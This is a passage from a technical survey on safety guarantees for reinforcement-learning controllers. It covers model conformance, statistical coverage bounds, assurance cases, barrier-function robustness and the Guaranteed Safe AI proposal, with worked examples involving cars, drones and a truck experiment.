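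Averaged over five training runs in Seaquest, the method earned higher rewards than two other safe learners built on DreamerV3 and had a low violation rate. However, DreamerV3 without protection also had a low violation rate for one of the two safety rules, because good play already satisfies most of that rule. In small environments with finitely many states, *RECREG* reached the required safety level in almost every case. Most exceptions were in the larger of these environments, where the learner has more trouble exploring and estimating the dynamics.

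## Evidence that the model covers the real system

A hard guarantee needs a model that permits everything the real system does, even if its predictions are imprecise. Conformance is the relation between the model and the real system that lets a property proved for the model carry over to the real system. Engineers can look for evidence of conformance in measurements, but measurements are finite, which changes the kind of guarantee they get.

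### Why a small average error is not enough

Suppose a car's brakes deliver 7.4 m/s² on 999 stops out of 1,000 but only 3 m/s² on the other, because of oil on the road. A model that always predicts 7.4 m/s² has an average error of only 0.0044 m/s². It predicts a stopping distance of 27 m from 20 m/s. On the oily stop, a car that starts braking 27 m from an obstacle hits it at 15.4 m/s (56 km/h).

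A cruder model only limits deceleration under full braking to between 3 and 10 m/s². It predicts individual stops poorly, but its range covers all of them, so a proof based on it also holds on the oily road. However, the proof must allow for a stopping distance of 66.7 m.

A model can fail to cover the real system because engineers usually fit models by minimising the average prediction error, which doesn't limit how far the real system can deviate from the model (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026, *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*). A model can also be too broad. If it allows the brakes to fail completely, for example, no controller can satisfy the contract. The designer therefore wants the smallest model that still contains the real system's behaviour.

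### Three conformance relations

A test case consists of a starting state and a planned sequence of commands. The same test case can produce different runs because of disturbances. A trace is the sequence of sensor readings, or outputs, from one run. Lützow and colleagues define three relations, each stricter than the one before.

Reachset conformance compares the outputs one time step at a time. For every test case and every step k, the model's set of possible outputs must contain the real system's:

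Yₖ(real) ⊆ Yₖ(model).

Trace conformance compares whole runs and requires every output trace of the real system to also be a trace of the model. Simulation conformance requires the model to reproduce the states and the outputs using the same disturbances for both.

Their pendulum example shows how trace conformance and reachset conformance differ. The pendulum hangs at rest, and the only uncertainty is whether a push in the first step moves it to an angle of a or −a. In the model, it stays at that angle for the next step. The model therefore has two traces, (a, a) and (−a, −a), and its set of possible angles is {a, −a} at both steps. Suppose a real pendulum goes from a to −a. Each angle is in the model's set for its step, so this run is compatible with reachset conformance. But the model cannot produce the trace (a, −a), so trace conformance fails. The statement "the angle never exceeds a"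 also holds for the real pendulum, but "a pendulum pushed to the right is still on the right one step later" holds only in the model.

Adding sensor noise to the model shows why simulation conformance is stricter still. The model can then produce the same measured angle through movement or through noise. It may therefore reproduce every measured trace with the wrong velocity, so a speed limit proved for the model may not hold for the real pendulum.

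The specification determines which relation a designer needs. Reachset conformance transfers requirements that some output never takes an unsafe value, such as G(d ≥ 0) for the car. Trace conformance also transfers LTL formulas over outputs, such as the submarine's 30-step rule from Seaquest, which links events at different times. Simulation conformance also transfers properties of the internal state, but it requires measurements of that state.

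The kind of conformance needed also depends on how the shield works. If the shield checks a fixed braking plan from start to finish, reachset conformance for the distance is enough. The invariant-set proof restarts from the current state in every period, so the real next state must be among those the model allows. Lützow and colleagues test simulation conformance this way, checking one transition at a time from each measured state.

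*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) describes reachset conformance as necessary and sufficient when only safety properties matter. Tang and Althoff (2024) chose it in *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* because they considered the stricter relations harder to achieve for robots with disturbances and sensor noise. They modelled a robot arm hitting a surface, with different dynamics before and during contact, and added uncertainty to both the motion and the time at which the dynamics switch. They collected data from two robots, each of which hit a rigid plane five times at each of seven speeds from 0.1 to 0.25 m/s.

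### Finding the smallest sets that contain the data

The method of Lützow and colleagues, called ConfID, keeps the designer's model and calculates how much uncertainty to add to it. It has five steps:

1. The designer supplies a nominal model, from physics or from other data, and decides where uncertainty enters. For the pendulum this is in five places: the initial angle, the initial velocity, the torque, a disturbance and the sensor noise. Each has an unknown half-width, and the vector α collects all five.
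2. The designer runs test cases on the real system and records the traces.
3. For each trace, the software computes what the nominal model predicts and how far the measurements differ from it. It also linearises the model around the prediction, which shows how much each uncertain quantity would shift each output.
4. A linear program finds the half-widths with the lowest cost γα, where γ measures how much each half-width enlarges the model's output sets. For every trace there must be deviations β, no larger than α, that reproduce the measured differences exactly.
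5. Since the linearised model is only an approximation, the software adds a further uncertainty that covers the linearisation error.

The relations differ only in step 4. For reachset conformance, the program may use a different β to account for each time step, whereas trace conformance requires one β that accounts for the whole trace. Trace conformance is therefore stricter but needs fewer variables, and on a simulated quadrotor with ten time steps its program took 1 s instead of 6.7 s. Lützow and Althoff extend the approach to models with unknown parameters and to models learned entirely from data.

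The program selects the explanation of the data that minimizes its objective, which may not be the true one. Suppose the nominal model brakes at 7 m/s², and after one second of full braking from 20 m/s the sensor reads 13.6 m/s instead of 13.0. Either the brakes were weaker by 0.6 m/s² or the sensor read 0.6 m/s too high. Both explanations fit the reading, but the first gives a stopping distance of 31.3 m and the second 28.6 m. Lützow and colleagues therefore state that when measurements are noisy, their guarantees apply to the measured quantities, not the true ones.

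### How the identified models performed

Lützow and colleagues tested ConfID on a simulated pendulum, a simulated quadrotor and recordings of a KUKA KR300 R2500, a six-joint industrial robot. In the simulations, the "real" pendulum was 5% longer than the modelled one, and the "real" quadrotor was 5% heavier. For each system, they drew 200 test cases, identified a model for each relation and tested it on 100 unseen cases. They repeated this 50 times. The table shows the average share of unseen pendulum cases that the models reproduced.

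| Model identified for | Unseen cases reproduced, reachset | Trace | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| Trace conformance | 99% | 98% | 5% |
| Simulation conformance | 100% | 100% | 99% |

A reachset-conformant model may fail to reproduce whole runs, as the zero in the first row shows. The model could reach nearly all the measured angles one at a time, but it could not produce a single measured sequence. On the quadrotor, the trace-conformant model's sets were only about 1% larger per output than the reachset-conformant model's, compared with 67% for simulation conformance. These results weaken the case for settling for reachset conformance, at least in systems like these.

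The compensation in step 5 also improved coverage. When the disturbances on the quadrotor were four times their normal size, a simulation-conformant model reproduced about 70% of unseen cases without compensation and about 96% with it. Compensation also made the sets about 30% larger.

The first baseline ran the same linear program on part of the data and rescaled the result by conformal prediction on the rest. The second put a box around the largest prediction errors and rescaled it in the same way. For the quadrotor, ConfID's reachset model covered at least 90% of unseen cases in all 50 repetitions. The first baseline fell below 90% in up to 12 repetitions and the second in up to 16, even though the box model's sets were about 30% larger.

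On the industrial robot, ConfID's trace-conformant model reproduced 98% of unseen cases, against about 96% for each baseline. However, each case was a half-second window drawn at random from one of 34 recorded trajectories, so this result is weak evidence about movements the robot has never made. Lützow and colleagues also filtered the recordings first, so the model covers the filtered signals and may miss a short jolt that the filter removed. The robot's friction changes so steeply near zero speed that, for the simulation-conformant model, the bound on the linearisation error grew without limit over several steps. Lützow and colleagues could therefore report multi-step coverage only for the linearised model.

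### From measured runs to unseen ones

No finite number of runs can prove that a model conforms to the real system, although a single run outside the model's reachable sets disproves it. Lützow and Althoff note that their own method can check conformance only for the samples at hand. They add that if the software that checks the data overestimates the reachable sets, the software that later verifies safety must overestimate them by at least as much, since a measurement may have fit only because of the first overestimate.

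What finite data can support is a bound on the coverage, the probability that the model reproduces a new test case. For n test cases and d fitted half-widths, Lützow and colleagues prove

Scenario optimization gives a lower bound on how much of the real system's behavior a model covers. Suppose the model's uncertainty set is fitted to a dataset D of n independent samples from the real system by solving a convex program with d decision variables, where n ≥ d and the program always has a unique solution. Coverage is the probability that a new sample from the same distribution falls inside the fitted set. For any ε between 0 and 1, Pr_D[ coverage ≥ 1 − ε ] ≥ 1 − Σᵢ C(n, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, with i running from 0 to d − 1, where Pr_D is the probability over random draws of D.

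Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cases out of n. When d = 1, the sum is (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the bound becomes the earlier formula for tests without failures. Each additional half-width requires more data. Showing a rate below one in a million at 95% confidence takes about 3 million runs with one half-width and 9.2 million with five.

For the pendulum, 500 traces guarantee 95% coverage with confidence above 99.9999%, and 98% coverage at the same confidence takes about 1,160 traces. For the robot's trace-conformant model, with seven half-widths and 200 test cases, the same formula guarantees about 94% coverage at 95% confidence. Coverage fell below the bound in 5 of 2,400 simulated pendulum data sets, while the theorem allowed 24.

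The bound is distribution-free, which means that it holds whatever the shape of the distribution of test cases. It still has premises:

- The test cases, including the new one, are independent draws from one distribution, and this is the distribution the system meets in use. If an engineer picks demanding test cases on purpose, the bound holds for demanding cases of that kind and not for ordinary operation.
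- The test cases used to weigh the cost γ are independent of those that constrain the half-widths.
- The linear program has a unique solution, and only the test cases that determine this solution matter. A tie-breaking rule can ensure uniqueness.

The first premise is the hardest to satisfy with a learning controller, since a new policy produces different runs.

A hard guarantee that rests on such a model becomes probabilistic. The proof still shows that every run the model contains is safe. But a real run may lie outside the model, and then the proof does not apply. So, with the stated confidence,

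Pr[violation] ≤ Pr[the run lies outside the model] ≤ ε.

The guarantee now holds with probability at least 1 − ε, at confidence level 1 − δ, rather than always. This is the two-layer form introduced at the start. A better proof cannot remove ε, because ε comes from the data.

Short test cases keep the predicted sets small, whereas predictions an hour ahead would be far too wide to prove anything. However, short test cases don't reduce the amount of driving needed. An hour of driving contains 7,200 windows of half a second, so keeping the hourly probability of leaving the model at 1% requires an ε of about 1.4 in a million per window. With seven half-widths and 95% confidence, this takes 8.5 million windows, or 49 days of driving. Using whole one-hour trips as test cases takes about 1,180 trips, which is also 49 days. Short windows may well require more driving, because neighbouring windows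 from one trip are not independent.

### Building a system model from conformant parts

Different companies often make the parts of a machine, and nobody can test the whole machine until late in development. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano et al., 2026) proves that reachset-conformant models of the parts combine into a reachset-conformant model of the whole. The parts may be connected in series, in parallel, in a feedback loop, or in any combination of these.

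The theorem has two conditions on the connections. In a feedback loop, the input at step k may depend only on outputs up to step k − 1. If a connection distorts the signal, for example through transmission errors, the designer needs a set that contains every possible distortion. Each part's model only has to conform to that part, so separate teams can build the models with different methods.

The statistical guarantees combine as well. If part i has dᵢ fitted half-widths and every part has n test cases, then

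expected coverage of the whole ≥ 1 − (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_N)/(n + 1).

This is the same bound as for a single model with all the half-widths, and it holds however the parts' errors depend on each other. However, the test cases for each part must be exchangeable with what the part experiences inside the complete system. A brake supplier who tests a hydraulic unit on a bench must feed it the kind of pressure commands that the car's controller will send. If the controller is learned, these commands may be unknown until training ends. The composed model is also usually more conservative than one fitted to the whole system.

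They ran eight test cases on a brake test bench, with different temperatures and wet, dry or corroded surfaces. A model fitted to six of them had sets that also contained the other two. But with six half-widths and six test cases, the formula guarantees an expected coverage of only 1 − 6/7, or 14%. They then combined a neural-network model of the hydraulics, which has 18 half-widths, with a friction model that has three. With 21 half-widths and eight test cases, the bound is negative and so guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing an expected coverage of 99% would take 2,099 test cases. They acknowledge that eight tests can demonstrate the workflow but can't provide useful coverage guarantees.

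The fitted half-widths may also attribute the variation to the wrong source. The paper calls friction a primary source of uncertainty, but in the model of the whole brake, the program set both half-widths for friction to zero and accounted for the variation with errors in the pressure and a fixed error in the torque. All eight tests used the same reference pressure of 54 bar. An error in the friction coefficient changes the torque in proportion to the pressure, so at 80 bar its effect would be about 1.5 times as large, while the fixed error in the model would stay the same. The model could therefore fail to cover the real brake's behavior at untested pressures.

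After a gain in the pressure controller was doubled, the next test run left the predicted sets between 0.2 and 0.4 s after the start. Enlarging the sets to contain the new run restored conformance without refitting the nominal model. If no data from the changed system exist yet, the designer can enlarge the sets by judgement, but this carries no statistical guarantee.

### Recording the evidence in an assurance case

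An assurance case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It is the natural place to record which conformance relation a proof relies on, how many test cases support that relation and where the test cases came from. Two frameworks from 2025 adapt assurance cases to RL.

AMLAS-RL, by Imrie and colleagues, has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data management, learning, verification and deployment. Each stage produces an argument for the safety case and documents that the next stage uses. Its main change is to data management. Supervised learning starts from a fixed data set, but an RL agent generates its own data, so this stage produces a training plan, an internal test plan and a verification plan instead. A separate team writes the verification plan, and the developers are not allowed to see it. If the agent trains in a simulator,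 this stage also includes checking whether the simulator reproduces the real dynamics and covers the operating environment. Conformance results would be much better evidence that it reproduces the dynamics than an average error would.

The worked example does not show that its model covers a real system, because it uses a simulated delivery vehicle and assumes that the simulator captures the vehicle's dynamics perfectly. The vehicle must reach its goal with a probability of at least 60%, spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones and collide with an obstacle on at most 10% of missions.

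| Test | Reached the goal | Average time in unsafe zones | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers, 1,000 random trials | 60.2% | 15.9 steps | 7.6% |
| Verifiers, 500 random trials | 60.8% | 15.5 steps | 5.4% |
| Verifiers, 250 trials starting near the obstacle | 57.6% | 23.5 steps | 7.6% |
| Verifiers, model checking | 60.4% | 17.5 steps | 5.8% |

The separate verification plan was useful because only the trials near the obstacle revealed a problem, and Imrie and colleagues conclude that development should return to the third stage. But some of the evidence accepted in the example does not show that the requirements are met. With 1,000 trials, a success rate of 60.2% has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so it does not show that the true rate is at least 60%. The limit of 20 steps applies to each mission, and an average of 15.9 does not rule out many missions that exceed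 it. The formulas for the model checker also swap two labels. The formula for reaching the goal uses the state that the paper defines as a collision, so read literally, it requires a collision probability of at least 60%. An assurance case makes such errors easier to find, but people still have to check for them.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Safety and Trustworthiness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Dearstyne, Alarcon Granadeno et al., 2025) presents SAFE-RL, which uses questions instead of claims on the grounds that an argument built from claims can reinforce its writers' bias. SAFE-RL divides three goals (real-world readiness, risk management and human control) into ten subgoals with 17 questions, and each answer needs supporting evidence. One subgoal covers the range of training scenarios, and another covers how well the agent's design suits its environment.

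Three developers of drones and ground vehicles tried it. One question was whether the system can detect situations outside its training experience. The first developer described a specific distance measure and alarm thresholds. The second admitted to having no complete answer and reasoned on the assumption that the system already had some anomaly detection. This answer revealed a gap that a checklist might have hidden. But the published table gives both answers the same tick, so a reader who counts ticks would miss the gap. Neither framework measures whether a model covers the real system, and an assurance case can be no stronger on this point than the measurements that support it.

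### The same structure for advanced AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving advanced AI systems the kind of guarantees this field seeks for machines. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Others can check this certificate. As with the car, the guarantee is conditional on the system model, which is much larger here.

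An obvious objection is that an adequate model may be out of reach for AI systems that act on people and institutions, such as those that give advice or trade on markets. The car's model needs two state variables and a limit on its brakes, and a test track can supply the measurements. In these more open environments, nobody has a list of the variables that matter, and nobody can draw independent test cases from the future. The system's own actions may also change how people behave. Without an adequate model, the certificate's mathematics is correct but doesn't guarantee safety in the real environment.

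Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model need not be complete. The detail it needs depends on the specification and on where the system operates, and designers can represent what they do not know as explicit uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues also expect machine learning to help build such models.

The reply is convincing for bounded tasks, for the same reason that a crude braking model can support a valid proof. A model of a chemical plant can ignore the stock market if the AI system can only move valves. The reply is much less convincing for a system that talks freely to millions of people. If the model includes everything those people might do in response, serious harm could follow almost any answer, so no useful policy would pass verification. Excluding most of those responses would let some policies pass, but it would require evidence that the excluded responses do not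 happen, and the coverage bounds above require repeated, independent trials under stable conditions. The disagreement is therefore largely about how many valuable tasks can be confined to settings where a conservative model is still useful.

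## How far a guarantee weakens when an assumption fails

Measurements can make an assumption credible, but they can't ensure it holds on every trip. When an assumption fails, the guarantee may survive, weaken or lapse. It survives if the proof doesn't depend on the false part. For example, brakes that deliver 11 m/s² violate the car's disturbance bound but only make the car stop sooner. The guarantee weakens if a theorem gives a weaker conclusion that depends on the size of the error. It lapses if no theorem covers the error.

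The size of an error in an assumption does not reliably predict its effect. A transition probability can be wrong by a factor of ten without affecting a hard guarantee, but brakes that are 1% weaker than assumed can cause a collision.

### Wrong probabilities and missing transitions

A hard guarantee for a model with finitely many states depends only on which transitions are possible. Jin and colleagues build a separate safety model that keeps every transition of the MDP but drops its probability. Suppose a designer estimates that a gust hits the drone in 5% of steps, and the true figure is 50%. The safety game has the same solution either way, so the shield blocks the same actions and the drone stays clear of the buildings. The drone may take a slower route, however, because its policy learned to expect calmer weather.

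Jin and colleagues even keep transitions with a listed probability of zero, because these may still happen. They leave out only transitions that the environment makes impossible.

A single missing transition can void the guarantee. The drone example assumes that the wind always blows from the southwest, so the model contains no gust that pushes the drone west. Flying close to the east wall of a building is therefore safe in the model. If the wind turns, one gust can push the drone into the wall, even though the shield verified every action.

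The guarantee still holds until the missing transition occurs. If that happens with probability at most q at each step, whatever came before, a run of H steps stays within the model with probability at least (1 − q)ᴴ. The hard guarantee then becomes a probabilistic one, with a failure probability of at most

1 − (1 − q)ᴴ.

For q = one in a million, this gives 3.5% per hour of driving, the same as the earlier per-step calculation. Designers would normally add a transition they know about to the model, so the bound is mainly useful for events they have left out on purpose, such as complete brake failure.

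A missing transition doesn't always lead to an accident. If the gust leaves the drone in the winning region, the induction starts again from the new state. If the gust pushes it outside that region, the shield may have no safe action available. Könighofer and colleagues recommend defining a fallback for this case, such as braking, landing or the safest remaining action. A fallback may prevent a crash, but it does not restore the guarantee.

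Adding every conceivable transition would avoid the problem but greatly enlarge the set of states considered possible. In an example from Jin and colleagues, an obstacle that moves at most one cell per step could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of their grid.

### How far a barrier function lets the state stray

With a barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set and negative outside, the designer can calculate how far an unmodelled disturbance can push the state out of that set. Suppose the shield enforces ḣ ≥ −γh in the model, where ḣ is the rate of change of h and γ is a constant per second (not a discount factor). A disturbance that the model leaves out makes h fall faster, by at most δ. For the real system, this leaves

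ḣ ≥ −γh − δ.

At h = 0 the right side is −δ, so the state can leave the safe set. But at h = −δ/γ the right side is δ − δ = 0, so h can't fall any further. A state that starts in the safe set therefore breaches its edge by at most

δ/γ.

If h is a distance, δ is 0.5 m/s and γ is 10 per second, the breach is at most 5 cm. A designer who knows δ can move the edge of the safe set inwards by that amount so that the original specification holds again.

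The disturbance can be a gust, a weak actuator, or an error in a learned model. Brunke and colleagues warn that if a shield relies on a learned estimate of how fast h changes, any error in the estimate can lead the shield to certify an unsafe action. The bound limits the damage from such errors if their size can be bounded.

Control engineers call this kind of degradation input-to-state safety. *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) defines a set as input-to-state safe if the state always stays in a slightly larger set, whose extra size depends on the largest disturbance. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) requires the larger set to grow with the disturbance and to equal the original set when there is no disturbance. *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) instead uses the name "disturbance-to-state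 safety", because the input is a disturbance and not a command, and traces such designs back to 2006.

A controller can be safe without having this property. Kolathaya and Ames give the example

ẋ = −x + x²u, with the safe set x ≤ 2.

Without a disturbance, the controller u = 0 is safe because x shrinks towards zero. If a disturbance adds 1 to the command, x rises at a rate of −2 + 4 = 2 when x = 2, and it keeps rising faster, passing every limit within 0.7 units of time. The controller u = −x² is also safe without a disturbance, and its correction is largest where a disturbance has the most effect, so x never exceeds 2.25 under the same disturbance. Neither controller would violate safety in tests without disturbances.

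More recent papers apply the idea to robots. *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (2025) and *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) treat the disturbance as something added to the command. This model describes a weak motor well, but not a wrong distance reading or another driver braking, so a designer has to bound the effect of those on h separately.

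### When the controller has no reserve

The bound δ/γ assumes the shield can still enforce its inequality outside the safe set. There h is negative, so the inequality requires h to rise, and the shield needs a command strong enough to raise it. Kolathaya and Ames therefore limit the disturbance so that the larger set stays within the region where the condition holds. *Barrier States Theory for Safety-Critical Multi-Objective Control* (2023) also notes that a large enough disturbance may end the guarantee.

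For the car, h = d − v²/(2b) changes at the rate −v(1 + a/b). Suppose the designer sets b to 5 m/s², although full braking delivers 6 m/s². At 20 m/s, full braking makes h rise at 4 m/s. If every braking command produces 1 m/s² too little deceleration, the rate falls by the same 4 m/s, and with γ = 10 per second, h falls at most 0.4 m below zero. With b = 6 m/s², even full braking only keeps h constant in the model. The bound then does not apply, because the car has no spare braking force to correct an error.

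The shield described earlier has this weakness. Suppose it has just verified an acceleration of 2 m/s² at 20 m/s, 36.0 m from the obstacle. The road is wet, so full braking delivers only 4 m/s². One control period later, the car is travelling at 20.2 m/s with 34.0 m left. The shield commands full braking, and the car hits the obstacle at

√(20.2² − 2 · 4 · 34.0) ≈ 11.7 m/s,

or 42 km/h. The acceleration made little difference. A car with these brakes needs 50 m to stop from 20 m/s, so it would have hit the obstacle at 10.6 m/s even if it had started braking at 36.0 m.

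The bound δ/γ greatly underestimates the breach here. The missing 2 m/s² makes h fall by about 6.7 m/s, and dividing this by 10 gives a breach of 0.67 m, but the car would need another 17 m. The table shows the same situation for other brakes.

| Real deceleration under full braking | Additional distance needed to stop | Impact speed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s², as assumed | none | none |
| 5.94 m/s² (1% less) | 0.3 m | 2.0 m/s (7 km/h) |
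| 5.4 m/s² (10% less) | 3.8 m | 6.4 m/s (23 km/h) |
| 4 m/s² | 17 m | 11.7 m/s (42 km/h) |
| 3 m/s² | 34 m | 14.3 m/s (51 km/h) |

The impact speed grows with the square root of the braking shortfall, so even a small shortfall causes a noticeable collision. However, a half-metre buffer would prevent the collision in the second row.

These speeds come from a new calculation with the real deceleration. The safety proof no longer applies, because it covers only brakes that deliver at least 6 m/s². A designer who doesn't know the real deceleration can still calculate such a table in advance and use it to choose a margin.

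### A truck that broke its safe distance

*Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) reports a road experiment in which a real truck used a barrier function whose model turned out to be wrong. The truck had to keep a safe distance from a vehicle that braked hard from 16 m/s. A hand-designed cruise controller chose the acceleration, and a barrier-function filter reduced it when necessary. The filter would work the same way with a learned controller.

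Alan and colleagues recorded the lead vehicle's motion once and streamed the recording to the truck to make the runs comparable. The filter kept the safe distance throughout in simulation but consistently failed to on the real truck.

The model assumed that the truck carries out each commanded acceleration immediately. The real truck responded with a delay, and its acceleration differed from the command by up to about 4 m/s². When Alan and colleagues added the measured difference to the simulation, the simulated truck also broke the safe distance, which is good evidence that this difference caused the real truck to break it.

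They then added a correction to the filter that allowed for a difference of 4.5 m/s² and made the truck brake earlier and harder. In one version the correction did not depend on the distance to the vehicle ahead, and in another it grew stronger as the truck came closer. They tried nine settings with three runs each, and the table shows five of these settings.

| Correction | Breach allowed by the theorem | Smallest margin observed | Increase in following distance |
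|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, strong | 40.5 m | 22.1 m | 25.4 m |
| Uniform, weaker | 202.5 m | 1.0 m | 4.7 m |
| Uniform, weakest | 253.1 m | −0.5 m | 3.5 m |
| Stronger at close range, first setting | 4.4 m | 0.4 m | 4.7 m |
| Stronger at close range, second setting | 3.8 m | −1.3 m | 2.2 m |

A negative margin means that the truck violated the safe distance. This happened in four of the nine settings, by at most 1.3 m, which is within the theorem's bound. The bound is much larger than the observed breaches because the filter's rate γ was only 0.1 per second, so every 1 m/s of unmodelled fall in h allows a breach of 10 m. Alan and colleagues themselves call the guarantees for the uniform correction nearly meaningless.

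Even the smallest allowed breach, 3.8 m, does not rule out a collision, because the safe distance is only 2 m when both vehicles have stopped. The theorem also assumes the filter can brake as hard as necessary, which no real truck can do. Three runs without a breach show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure probability is at most 63%. The limit of 4.5 m/s² came from measurements of the same manoeuvre, so it may be too low for a loaded truck or a wet road. The experiment is more useful for showing how a guarantee failed despite a sound proof, and how engineers can find the cause and repair the design.

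### Small errors in transition probabilities

Probabilistic guarantees depend on the transition probabilities themselves, and small errors in these can add up over a run. Suppose that for every state and action, the total variation distance between the real and the modelled distribution of the next state is at most ε. Imagine a real run and a simulated run that start in the same state. It is possible to draw their next states together so that each has the correct distribution and the two agree with probability at least 1 − ε. As long as the runs agree, the policy has the same information in both, and it can make the same choices. The runs therefore agree for H steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ᴴ. An event can happen in one run and not in the other only if they have separated, so its probabilities in the two systems differ by at most

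1 − (1 − ε)ᴴ ≤ Hε.

Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, prove a more general version in which the two models may have different states, as with a car and its finite abstraction. They also show that the bound is tight. Their proof covers systems without a choice of action, but they note that it can be adapted to MDPs.

With ε = 0.0001 and 1,000 steps, the bound is 0.095, so if the model gives a collision risk of 0.001, the real risk may be as high as 0.096. This happens, for example, if the model puts the chance of a brake failure at one in a million per step and the real chance is 101 in a million. The distributions differ by only 0.0001 at each step, but the risk over 1,000 steps is about 0.096 instead of 0.001.

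Such an error can be hard to notice in a single run. Bian and Abate show that someone who sees one run and guesses which of two equally likely models produced it is right with probability at most ½ + ½ · 0.095, or about 55%. The same two models can differ in collision risk by a factor of 96.

The bound also becomes useless as runs get longer. With ten steps per second and the same ε, it passes 50% after about 12 minutes and reaches 97% after an hour. A robust MDP often gives a less pessimistic bound, because errors that don't lead towards an unsafe state don't increase it.

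Relative errors do much less damage. Suppose each real transition probability is at most 0.1% larger than the modelled one, so that 1% in the model means at most 1.001% in reality. The probability of a particular run is a product of transition probabilities, so over 1,000 steps it grows by a factor of at most

1.001¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.7.

The collision risk is the sum of the probabilities of all runs that end in a collision, so it also grows by at most this factor, from 0.001 to 0.0027.

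This limit requires the model to include every possible transition. If the model gives a transition zero probability, 0.1% more is still zero, so a missing transition violates the limit however rare it is. The limit is also much harder to establish from data. Estimating a probability of one in a million to within 0.1% of its value, with 95% confidence, takes about 4 trillion observations, so a designer would usually need a physical argument instead.

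Errors can also build up along a chain of models, for example when an engineer compares the car with a simulator and the simulator with a finite abstraction. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) compares several definitions of approximate equivalence between models. Under the definition that Bian and Abate use, the errors add, so two comparisons with ε = 0.0001 each give an overall ε of at most 0.0002. This additive bound fails under some other definitions, including one that calls two models close if small changes to their probabilities make them equivalent. Anyone who combines several comparisons in a safety argument therefore has to state which definition they use.

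### Gusts that come in succession

A model can have the right probability for every step and still give the wrong risk. Suppose a drone crashes only if gusts hit it in both of the next two steps, and the probability of a gust in each step is 5%. If the gusts are independent, the risk is 0.05 · 0.05 = 0.25%. But wind tends to persist. If a gust continues into the next step with probability 90%, the risk is 0.05 · 0.9 = 4.5%, 18 times as high.

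In the wind experiment of Könighofer and colleagues, one of the shields allows a risk of up to 3%. A shield with this limit that modelled gusts as independent would allow the manoeuvre, even though the manoeuvre's real risk is above 3%. Counting gusts would not reveal the mistake, because they occur in 5% of steps whether or not they are independent.

The bound for small errors does not help here because it requires the modelled probabilities to be nearly right after every possible history. Right after a gust, the real probability of another is 90% and the modelled one is 5%, so ε is 0.85. Including the current wind in the state fixes this by making the persistence of gusts part of the model.

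Assuming independence can also overestimate the risk. Suppose instead that a single gust at any time during 20 steps causes a crash. The risk is then 64% if gusts are independent but only about 14% if they persist, because persistent gusts come in fewer, longer spells. A designer therefore can't treat independence as a cautious assumption without knowing how the system fails.

A shield with a hard guarantee avoids this problem because its model allows a gust at every step. Its guarantee therefore covers consecutive gusts, however often they occur.

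### Shields in a changed environment

Many tests of shields leave the safety model correct. Jin and colleagues, for example, trained an agent on small grids and then changed the grid for two tests. In one, new obstacles blocked the route the agent had learned. In the other, a gate on that route stayed closed until the third step. The agent without a shield collided both times, and the shielded agents did not. Jin and colleagues report example routes and average path lengths, but no violation rates.

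The agent's own model of the grid was out of date in these tests, but the shield had correct information about the obstacles and the gate. The safety theorem covers this case, so the absence of collisions was expected. A test of the guarantee itself would have to hide an obstacle from the shield. The tests do show how an outdated policy reduces performance. With a simple shield that replaced every unsafe action with a stop, the agent stayed in front of the new obstacles indefinitely. With the predictive shield looking one step further ahead, it reached the goal on a path about 6% longer than the shortest one.

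The experiments by Hamel-De le Court and colleagues with point estimates and by Cano Córdoba and colleagues in CARLA come closer to such a test, because the shield's own model contained errors in both.

### Measuring what a controller tolerates

*Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) describes possible changes to a controller's environment by parameters, such as a vehicle's mass or the size of a sensor error. It defines the controller's robustness as the largest set of parameter values for which every run satisfies the specification. Testing a few changed environments does not show how large this set is. The paper writes specifications in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for continuous quantities and time limits. The logic assigns each run a number that shows by how much the run satisfies or violates the formula. For G(d ≥ 0), this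 number is the smallest distance to the obstacle during the run.

In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a controller has to balance a pole on a moving cart. The pole stays upright if the cart weighs 1 kg and the controller pushes it with 10 N, but falls over if the same controller pushes with 20 N. Since large deviations like this are less likely in practice, Zhang and colleagues look for the smallest deviation that causes a violation.

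Computing the full set of tolerable deviations is intractable, because the set may have any shape and an engineer would have to rule out a violation in every run. The engineer therefore uses two nested searches. The outer search proposes a deviation, and the inner search simulates the changed system and looks for the run that violates the specification most. The result guides the outer search towards smaller deviations that still cause violations.

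In preliminary tests on a benchmark with classical and learned controllers, the method found small deviations that led to violations. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) call the property tolerance in *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems*, and again report that their search finds small violations effectively.

A violation found this way proves, at least in the simulator, that the tolerance is no larger than the deviation that caused the violation. Finding no violation is only weak evidence of safety, because the search may have missed one. The result also depends on the parameters the engineer chose. If oil on the road is not among them, the search can't find a crash that oil would cause. Which deviation counts as "smallest" also depends on the units, since there is no natural way to compare an extra kilogram with an extra newton.

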